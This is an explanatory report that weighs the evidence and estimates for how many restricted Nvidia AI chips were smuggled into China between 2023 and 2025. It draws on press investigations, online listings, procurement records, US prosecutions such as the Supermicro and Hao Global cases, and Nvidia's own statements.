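# How many Nvidia AI chips were smuggled into China, 2023–2025: the evidence and the estimates

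## What counts as smuggling an Nvidia chip into China, and why is there no official count?

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the world's AI chips, the processors (also called GPUs) that data centres use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China without a licence. Chinese buyers have continued to obtain them, typically through front companies elsewhere in Asia. No government or company has published a count of how many they obtained between 2023 and 2025, so the number can only be estimated.

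The published figures measure different things, so they look far apart but do not contradict each other. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 physical chips were smuggled in 2024. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates the total computing power smuggled through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 "H100-equivalents" (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Its yearly figures begin in 2024.

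### Which chips were illegal to ship, and when

Smuggling a chip into China means physically moving a controlled model there without the licence that US law requires. The list of controlled models grew and then shrank slightly.

| Date | What the US government did | Main Nvidia models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence for exports to China | A100, H100 |
| October 2023 | Extended the requirement to the versions Nvidia had made for China after the first ban | A800, H800 |
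| April 2025 | Required a licence for the weaker chip that had replaced them | H20 |
| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restriction | H20 |
| December 2025 | Decided to allow sales under licence | H200 |

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) dates the first restrictions to August 2022, when Washington announced controls affecting the A100 and H100. The Commerce Department's general rule on advanced chips followed in October. The October 2023 rule also covers the B200, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation that came out at the end of 2024.

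The two relaxations had little effect during this period. Licences for the H20 came in August 2025, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them, and the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. There was therefore no lawful way for an H200 to reach a Chinese data centre in 2025.

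Some banned models were once legal to sell to China, so their presence there doesn't prove smuggling. Chinese companies could buy A100s until 2022, and A800s and H800s until October 2023. Grunewald and Fist concede that the A100s in the earliest smuggling reports, from 2023, could have come from stockpiles. The best-known case is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek and its parent company say they acquired their A100s and H800s before each was restricted. This is the companies' own account, but the chip models are consistent with it. The origin of an H20 is even less clear, because China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of them before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI.

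Grunewald and Fist date the H100's launch to March 2023, after the controls were in force, so China should have had no legal stock of it to resell. A genuine photograph of an H100 or a B200 on a Shenzhen workbench is good evidence of smuggling, but one of an A100 is weak evidence unless something also shows when the chip arrived.

### Renting, diverting and arriving

A Chinese company can also use a banned chip without importing it, for example by renting time over the internet on H100s in a Malaysian data centre. Throughout 2023–2025, US rules generally permitted this remote access, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government barred China from renting large quantities of the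 chips it may not buy. That change does not make rentals from earlier years smuggling.

Since October 2023, the licence requirement has also applied to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even when the chips are going to another country. A Chinese-owned firm that bought H100s for a site in Malaysia could therefore break US export law even if none of the chips entered China. That purchase would count as an export violation but should not be included in a count of chips smuggled into China.

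Most of the confusion in the evidence, though, comes from treating diversion and arrival as the same thing. Grunewald and Fist describe the usual route. A shell or front company in a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia, buys the chips and re-exports them to China, sometimes with a false label or an extra stop to make them harder to trace. Until November 2026, a shipment to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia generally needed no US licence, so the first leg looked like any other sale. The diversion happens when the chips leave the buyer or destination named on the paperwork.

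Investigators outside China mostly see this step. They can find that a company bought more chips than it could house, or that servers are missing from the data center where they should be. Those servers may be in China, in a warehouse along the way, or with another buyer in the region, so Epoch AI warns that some of the chips in its list of alleged diversions may never have reached China. Reporters inside China can see chips on sale but seldom learn which export scheme supplied them. The same chip may therefore appear in a US indictment as diverted and later in a newspaper as a vendor's stock, and adding the two kinds of evidence together would count it twice.

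### Chips, dollars and H100-equivalents

Counting physical chips is the most natural way to measure the trade, but smugglers often deal in servers, which typically hold eight GPUs each, so it is easy to confuse the number of servers with the number of chips. A bigger drawback is that a chip count gives an A100 from 2020 the same weight as a B200 from 2024.

H100e corrects for that. Epoch AI bases its conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second, the number of low-precision calculations a chip can do each second without a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Its list of cases implies the conversion rates. One entry counts about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, as about 141,000 H100e. If the other 40,000 chips count as one H100e each, the B200s account for the remaining 101,000, or about 2.5 each. Another entry counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e, or about 0.3 each.

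Take a shipment of 60 H100s and 40 B200s. It contains 100 chips, and its computing power is

60 × 1 + 40 × 2.5 = 160 H100e.

A shipment of 100 A100s equals only about 32 H100e. The unit also affects the published totals. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e corresponds to about 466,000 chips in its model, because many of the chips Epoch thinks went to China in 2025 were Blackwells.

Dollar figures are the hardest to convert into chip counts because someone has to assume a price. Epoch AI's list values 5,600 H100s at $140 million and another 10,000 at $250 million, both at the manufacturer's price of $25,000 a chip. It also includes a broker's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. A report of $100 million in smuggled H100s could therefore mean 4,000 chips or 2,000. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, but Grunewald and Fist read the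 press reports as showing that smuggled chips cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States. Part of the disagreement may be over what each price includes, since a server contains processors, memory and networking parts as well as GPUs.

H100e measures how fast a chip calculates but not how fast it moves data in and out of memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The H20 is slow at calculation, so the $18 billion that China spent on it bought only about 220,000 H100e. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. Yet the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its speed of connection to other chips, neither of which H100e includes. This flaw is tolerable in comparisons among H100s, H200s and B200s, which make up most of the alleged smuggling, but serious in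 percentages that compare smuggled chips with China's legal H20s.

### Why nobody has counted

Nvidia doesn't always know where its chips end up, because it sells most of them to partner companies, which build them into servers and sell those on, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. US law gives these firms little reason to track the goods further. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, and Grunewald and Fist argue that companies therefore do only enough checking to stay out of legal trouble. In June 2025 they proposed, among other remedies, a duty to notify the government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. Without such a duty, there was no register that anyone could use to count the missing chips.

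The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls, is responsible for finding smuggled chips. Its 2024 export enforcement budget was $55 million for every kind of controlled export, including goods bound for Russia. Grunewald and Fist found that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

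The Chinese authorities are unlikely to produce a count. Epoch AI points out that selling these chips is legal in China, even when exporting them there broke US law. Chinese police therefore have no obvious reason to raid the vendors, and researchers have no seizure statistics like those they use to study the drug trade. Independent investigators would also struggle to count the chips. They could trace Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage, but Grunewald and Fist note that nobody in China has a similar motive to collect evidence. Anyone who tried would risk state retribution.

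That leaves prosecutions as the main official source, and their number depends on how hard the government looks as well as on how much smuggling there is. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that insiders accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing cases, and that some of the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If the insiders are right, the court record understates what the government had reason to suspect. Grunewald and Fist note that a lack of detailed data does not prove a lack of smuggling. It does not prove a large amount either, so any total needs evidence beyond weak inspections. In December 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had testified before Congress, the Council on Foreign Relations still described the number of chips that reached China as unknown, according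 to EconoTimes.

### The Singapore figure

Because there is so little official data, people have used figures that Nvidia publishes for other purposes, most often its revenue from Singapore. Nvidia (2025) reports $23.7 billion in revenue from Singapore for the year to January 2025, which was 18 percent of its total revenue and up from $2.3 billion two years before. Grunewald and Fist call this Nvidia's "exports to Singapore". They argue that Southeast Asia has too few AI companies to use so many chips, and infer that a reasonable share was bound for China.

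The premise is mistaken. Nvidia sorted that revenue by the address to which it sent the bill, and a footnote to the same table says that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices while the products almost always go elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of total revenue. (Even this figure has gone astray in the retelling. NBC Miami (2025) put the shipments at about $473 million, which is 2 percent of the Singapore revenue. Two percent of Nvidia's total revenue is $2.6 billion.)

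Singapore's government gives the same explanation. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) relays Nvidia's account that many customers use Singapore entities to buy products destined for the United States and other Western countries. A minister later told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024, while 22 percent of sales were billed there (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia stated in its filing for the quarter to April 2025 that US-based customers had placed over 99 percent of the orders, by value, for controlled data-centre chips billed to Singapore.

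Chips could still have been smuggled through Singapore. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors, so a US-based customer may resell the finished servers, and the filing does not cover those resales. The billing figure does not show how many chips were smuggled, and most of the 18 percent of revenue it represents was invoiced to American companies.

Nvidia has since dropped the Singapore line. In late 2025 it began to sort revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years to match. For the year to January 2025, the change raised reported US revenue from $61.3 billion to $77.5 billion, and revenue from China, including Hong Kong, from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. The extra $7.9 billion shows that Chinese-headquartered customers had been paying some of their bills through addresses outside China. That total covers everything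 Nvidia sells, including gaming chips and the H20s that were legal all that year, and the accounts do not break it down by model, so it cannot be used to work out how much, if any, was smuggled.

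## What have reporters found on sale in China?

Selling banned Nvidia chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise them, and some will talk to journalists anonymously. Reporters have visited the markets since 2023. Their first stories described vendors who could supply a handful of A100s. By 2025, a single distributor was selling hundreds of eight-chip servers. The evidence for these quantities ranges from a shopkeeper's word to signed contracts.

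### 2023: a few A100s at a time

Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023) describes a visit to Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district. The shops did not advertise the chips, but two vendors offered small numbers of A100s for $20,000 each, double the usual price. In all, the reporters spoke with ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China. All ten could easily get small numbers of A100s, but only one could get H100s. A procurement website listed about 40 sellers of A100s. A month later, *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban* (Lim, 2023) reported small quantities of both models on Chinese e-commerce sites.

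The customers also wanted only a few cards each. A Hong Kong start-up was looking for two to four, and a university economics department had bought four. Vendors said they picked up surplus stock after Nvidia's large shipments to American firms, or imported through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Both routes supplied only small quantities. By comparison, the research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s.

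Reuters could not estimate the size of the trade. The A100s could have been old legal stock, and the only evidence of smuggling is what the vendors said about their suppliers. Some vendors also warned that sellers were passing off refurbished chips as A100s.

### 2024: orders in the thousands

A Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2024 found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia products, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Buyers could usually get them within weeks, and some distributors sold complete eight-chip servers for around $300,000. The Journal also found a Chinese student who had earned $600 by carrying six chips through Singapore customs. The quantities were too small for a tech giant but could meet the needs of a start-up or a small research institute.

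It is unclear how many of the 70 sellers had chips. Grunewald and Fist write that the Journal's reporters verified 25. Epoch AI says only that the reporters had direct contact with those 25, which is weaker evidence that they had chips. Many sellers handled dozens of chips a month, but the Journal was vague about the total.

A month later, Swanson and Fu described much larger orders in the New York Times article *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. By Epoch AI's count, the newspaper found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell banned chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another businessman said he had shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged an April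 delivery for $103 million. This was more evidence than most vendors would show, but all of it came from the seller. Swanson and Fu said the overall scale of the trade was unclear.

The same month, The Information, a technology news site, published Qianer Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*. The article drew on procurement documents and interviews with eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorised distributors. In one case, an electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped the buyer set up a shell company there, with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect. Some weeks later, according to Grunewald and Fist's summary, the chips went on to the buyer in China. This is one of the few press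 accounts that follow the same chips from the order to the Chinese customer.

Epoch AI's list of cases includes a third large deal, in which a seller called Mike handled 4,800 chips worth $230 million at resale prices. The three deals total about 9,200 chips, at similar prices of roughly $48,000 to $51,500 a chip. The similarity makes it less likely that the deals were invented outright, though anyone in the trade would know the going rate. The servers in the Journal's report were cheaper, at about $37,500 a chip.

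GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that Nvidia's high-end chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. Low rents suggest that the chips were not very scarce, but weak demand could also have kept rents low. In the same period, the founder of a Chinese start-up estimated that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, though this is one person's guess.

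### The first Blackwell orders

In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese resellers were taking orders for servers with Blackwell chips, the generation Nvidia had launched three months earlier. James Luo, a vendor in Shenzhen, said that a customer in Shanghai had ordered more than a dozen servers in January. The newspaper saw a contract and transaction records showing that the customer had put about $3 million into an escrow account. At the usual eight chips per server, the order was for roughly 100 chips or more.

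The millions paid into escrow are better evidence than an advertisement, because the customer evidently expected to receive something. They don't show that the servers arrived, since Luo had yet to ship them and planned to do so by mid-March. WorldECR's *WSJ* (2025), a trade-press summary of the Journal's report, reports that some sellers promised delivery within six weeks. However, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries* points out that Nvidia had said its latest chips were sold out until October. Those sellers either had access to chips that Nvidia had already allocated to someone else or were promising more than they could deliver.

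### The Financial Times's billion dollars

The best-known figure for sales inside China comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered the country in three months. The period began when Washington restricted the H20 in April and ended when it lifted the restriction in July. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*, the figure is based on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces had sold B200s, H100s and H200s. The B200 was the most sought-after and the most widely available.

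Singh's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* reports that several distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups. The distributors made little effort to hide, and Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes advertisements on Chinese social media showing boxed servers with Supermicro and Asus logos. Both manufacturers denied knowing how their products got there, and Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. Some sellers offered to test the chips for the buyer. One distributor said there was no shortage of goods and compared the market to a seafood market.

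The $1 billion figure is an estimate based on contracts. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" that amount. A contract is stronger evidence than a vendor's claim because it fixes a price and a quantity, but the goods may arrive late or not at all. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

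DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* names a distributor, Gate of the Era, that reportedly sold several hundred servers for nearly $400 million. That is a large part of the total value of reported sales.

To turn dollars into chips, one needs the price of a server. PC Gamer gives $489,000, about 50% above the average American price for similar products. DIGITIMES gives a range of 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or $420,000 to $490,000, for a server with eight B200s, so the widely repeated figure is the top of the range. Traders interviewed separately for BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, put such a server at more than 3 million yuan. If all the money went on B200 servers at the higher price, then

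$1,000,000,000 ÷ $489,000 ≈ 2,045 servers, and 2,045 × 8 ≈ 16,400 chips.

The lower price gives about 19,000 chips. Epoch AI gets a higher number, 24,000, because it assumes that only 55% of the chips were B200s and the rest were weaker models.

| How the $1 billion is read | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All B200s, at $489,000 per server | 16,400 | 41,000 |
| All B200s, at $420,000 per server | 19,000 | 48,000 |
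| Epoch AI's mix, 55% B200s | 24,000 | 44,000 |

The highest chip count is almost 50% above the lowest, but all three readings give nearly the same computing power because a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. H100e is therefore the safer unit for this report.

Epoch AI's chip count is hard to reconcile with the higher server price. At that price, its 13,200 B200s would have cost $807 million of the Financial Times's $1 billion total, leaving about $18,000 for each of the other chips, which is less than the manufacturer's price for an H100. At $420,000 per server, about $28,000 would be left for each, which is possible but cheap compared with the large deals of 2024. The Financial Times gave the $1 billion as a minimum, though, so a higher total could also explain the discrepancy.

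The quarter was not typical of 2025, so multiplying its sales by four, which gives $4 billion or about 65,000 B200s, could overstate the year's total. The H20 restriction had pushed Chinese companies towards the gray market by taking away a chip they could buy legally. Epoch AI thinks gray-market demand fell when Washington lifted the restriction, and considers it unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing restricted H20 imports. The supply of B200s had also changed, since the January order reported by the Journal was for little more than a dozen servers and larger sales began in May. About 40% of the money went to one distributor, Gate of the Era, so a good or bad quarter for that company would change the annual total considerably. The estimate could also be too low, because the newspaper could count only the sales that its contracts and sources revealed.

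Adding these chips to the ones in later American court cases could count some of them twice. The report repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's servers, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of them came through the scheme for which prosecutors later charged Supermicro employees.

### Chips already in use

Demand for repairs is also evidence that restricted chips are in use in China. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace these chips there, so their owners turn to independent workshops. BNN Bloomberg reports that about a dozen small firms now repair them, according to two of the firms, both in Shenzhen. The two mostly fix H100s, but also work on A100s and other models. One began repairing AI chips in late 2024 and handles up to 500 a month, charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. Its test room can hold 256 servers. The other firm repairs up to 200 chips a month.

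These numbers allow a rough check on how many chips are in use. At full capacity, the two firms would repair 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. Industry sources said a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If so, a steady 8,400 repairs a year would imply 17,000 to 42,000 working chips.

Not all of those would be smuggled. The workshops probably don't run at full capacity all year, and some of the A100s they fix entered China legally. On the other hand, around ten other firms do similar work, and H100s were so new in mid-2025 that many would not yet have needed repair. The calculation is not enough to establish a total, but it makes it hard to believe that China had only a few thousand H100s.

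*The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*, an investigation that the computer-hardware outlet Gamers Nexus first released as a video in August 2025, followed the trade through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and several other cities. The team recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, users and repairers. The investigation puts the market at billions of dollars a year, but its evidence is individual encounters rather than a count. The market it describes may include gaming hardware as well as data-centre chips, since one interviewee buys video cards in the United States, strips out the GPUs and ships them to Chinese companies.

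The most prominent alleged user is DeepSeek. *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (The Information, December 2025) cites six people with knowledge of the matter, who said the company was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. By their account, smugglers first installed the chips in data centres in countries allowed to buy them. *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (Bloomberg, 2025) adds that the servers passed an inspection there before the smugglers took them apart and shipped them to China. According to The Decoder, the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport.

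Unlike DeepSeek's older A100s and H800s, any Blackwells can't be left over from legal purchases, because exporting them to China always required a licence. All six of the story's sources are anonymous, which weakens it. TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a senior US official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, but the official may have relied on some of the same people.

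### Do online listings add up to 100,000 chips?

Grunewald and Fist tried to measure the open market directly. In late 2024 they ran automated searches of three Chinese websites: the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, and Baidu Tieba, a forum where people also trade goods. They then checked by hand whether each listing claimed to offer a controlled chip. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. The total is then

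57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

which they round to about 100,000 H100s.

Only some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, so the calculation assumes that all the others, including every seller on the other two sites, had just as much. Sellers with large stocks were probably more likely to state them, which would inflate the total. Grunewald and Fist also think some listings were probably fake or offered counterfeit goods. If half were, the total would drop to about 49,000.

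Their reading of the press reports is hard to reconcile with these averages. They calculate that the average vendor sells about 200 controlled chips a year. At that rate, a server seller would need six years to clear a stock of 1,200. Some vendors sell far more, but the stock figures still look too large. At the manufacturer's price of $25,000 a chip, 98,400 H100s would be worth almost $2.5 billion. It would be surprising for small traders to hold that much unsold stock while customers waited weeks for delivery. More plausibly, many sellers gave the number they thought they could order.

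Even an accurate stock figure would leave out chips that vendors had already sold and large sales that never appeared online, so it would not show how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Grunewald and Fist recommend treating the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. They are good evidence of that, but the 100,000 figure should be given almost no weight.

### Purchase records

Chinese universities and state institutes publish records of many of their purchases, and as buyers they have no sales to promote. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for the 2024 New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls. Some of the organisations in the documents were on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, for supporting China's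 military modernisation.

C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven servers, for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The Financial Times's $1 billion would buy about 300 times as many chips. C4ADS also used trade data from Southeast Asia to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

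Purchases reported later were of similar size. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted chips in recent years. *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026) describes one purchase, in which Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000.

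Such records are good evidence that the chips reached particular institutions, but not of how many reached China, because C4ADS could count only chips the documents named explicitly. The university contracts it examined bundled the chips into multimillion-dollar purchases, which makes them easy to miss.

Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. This is the largest published figure for companies, but it counts the chips they planned to install rather than the chips they bought.

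### What market reporting overcounts and misses

Vendors have good reason to exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and reporters can rarely inspect a warehouse. Contracts and escrow records are stronger evidence, but a deal can still fall through after the customer has paid a deposit.

Several sellers may also be offering the same chips. According to Grunewald and Fist, most of the sellers in the press investigations told reporters that they worked with multiple distributors. If four sellers advertise the same distributor's 500 chips, their listings will add up to 2,000. Adding up the stock that sellers describe in interviews leads to the same mistake. Adding up completed sales is safer, although a chip that passes from one broker to another before it reaches its user can still be counted twice.

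Large private purchases go uncounted because a company that wants thousands of chips has little need to visit a market stall. Grunewald and Fist expect such buyers to negotiate directly with suppliers higher up the supply chain, where prices are lower and deliveries more reliable. The appliance company did this when it went to a Malaysian broker for its 2,400 H100s, and the public learned of the order only because people involved in the trade talked to a reporter.

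## Nvidia said it saw no evidence of diversion: what do court cases and inspections show?

Nvidia's public position on smuggling has shifted several times since 2024.

| Date | What Nvidia said |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Its partners must obey the export rules |
| May 2025 | Jensen Huang, the chief executive: there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" |
| July 2025 | Data centres built from smuggled parts are inefficient and get no support from Nvidia |
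| November 2025 | Huang repeats that there is no diversion |
| April 2026 | Huang: Nvidia's market share in China has "dropped to zero" |
| May 2026 | Diversion is "a recipe for failure" |
| 2026 | Any smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" |

Senator Elizabeth Warren collected Huang's statements in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The "recipe for failure" line is from an Nvidia spokesperson quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

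Nvidia makes four separate claims here: there is no evidence of smuggling, smuggled data centres don't work well, Nvidia doesn't support them, and the amounts are small. Each could be true while the others are false. For example, Nvidia could refuse to repair smuggled servers that work well.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

One large case was already public when Huang spoke in May 2025. That February, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a $390 million case linked to Aperia, a local cloud company. The men allegedly lied to suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying. Singapore's government said the servers had gone to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but it did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Because the charge is fraud, prosecutors can win without proving that any chip reached China.

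US prosecutors have brought at least five cases of their own.

| US case | Alleged or admitted amount | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion in servers sold to an intermediary, at least $510 million of them sent to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant who has not appeared |
| Hao Global (Texas) | At least $160 million in exports and attempted exports | The company and its owner pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
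| Florida | 400 A100s exported, two more shipments stopped | Four people charged |
| California | More than $300 million in servers | One man charged |
| Thailand route | Orders for about 1,250 servers, all of which failed | Three people charged |

The biggest case concerns Supermicro, the American server maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, alleges that Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw and two other men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers and pose as their final user, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

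The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In its announcement, the Justice Department put a value only on the servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. Press reports, however, tend to treat the full $2.5 billion as the value of what was diverted. Freifeld (2026), for example, writes in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that prosecutors accused the men of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology.

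The real amount is probably higher, since prosecutors valued only about three weeks of a scheme that they say ran for more than a year. They also say the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China. But an FBI official quoted in the same announcement refers to "hundreds of servers", so the number of servers is very uncertain. For this one intermediary, the total lies between an alleged minimum of $510 million and a ceiling of $2.5 billion.

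In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in the Supermicro case, including conspiracy to break export controls. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The third man has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea makes it very hard to argue that the scheme was invented, but no trial has yet tested the dollar amounts.

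The Hao Global case is smaller and better proved. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each. Fewer may have reached China, because the total includes failed attempts and some chips went elsewhere. More than $50 million in funding was wired from China, and investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that does not exist.

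The Florida case is much smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a front company called Janford Realtor, which never sold any real estate. It allegedly got 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Police and customs investigators stopped two later shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s.

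In the most recent case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), prosecutors accuse the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles of smuggling the servers to China. He was arrested in October 2026, and any shipments he made that year would fall outside a count for 2023–2025.

### Was there really "no evidence"?

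Taken literally, Huang's claim was wrong by November 2025. He repeated it on 20 November, the day the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests. Hsu had pleaded guilty six weeks earlier, although the court papers were still sealed.

The 17 May statement is easier to defend. Smugglers had allegedly sent $510 million worth of Supermicro servers to China in the weeks just before it, but they were hiding the shipments from Supermicro's own compliance staff, so Huang had no obvious way to know about them. He did have the Singapore charges and two years of press reports, which were evidence of diversion, though not proof.

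Nvidia's best defence, which Patel says it has repeated many times, is that it can't see diversion once hardware leaves authorised channels. That is plausible, given its layers of resellers, but it makes "no evidence" much less reassuring, because Nvidia would then have no evidence of diversion however many chips were smuggled.

By May 2026 Nvidia had in effect dropped its claim that it saw no evidence of diversion. Its spokesperson told Gerut that the company's own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, so it had evidence of at least attempted diversion.

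### The missing Megaspeed chips

Nvidia went to look for its chips in only one case, that of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had located about 86,000 of them, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those 50,000 are two to three times as many chips as the $1 billion reported by the Financial Times would have bought.

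Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies diverting any. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. But it had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 short. In December, it said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, without saying how many chips they held. This account comes from *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

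The gap might therefore be a bookkeeping error. If Nvidia started from an incomplete list of sales, its inspectors could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000 stored in another warehouse. Megaspeed could also lawfully rent chips to Chinese customers over the internet, which gave it a reason to buy far more than Southeast Asia needed.

There are reasons to doubt the inspections, though. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that. Even careful inspectors can be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only matched serial numbers to a list would count the dummies as real servers. To settle the question,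 Nvidia would need to show that the machines were running or publish a full count by site.

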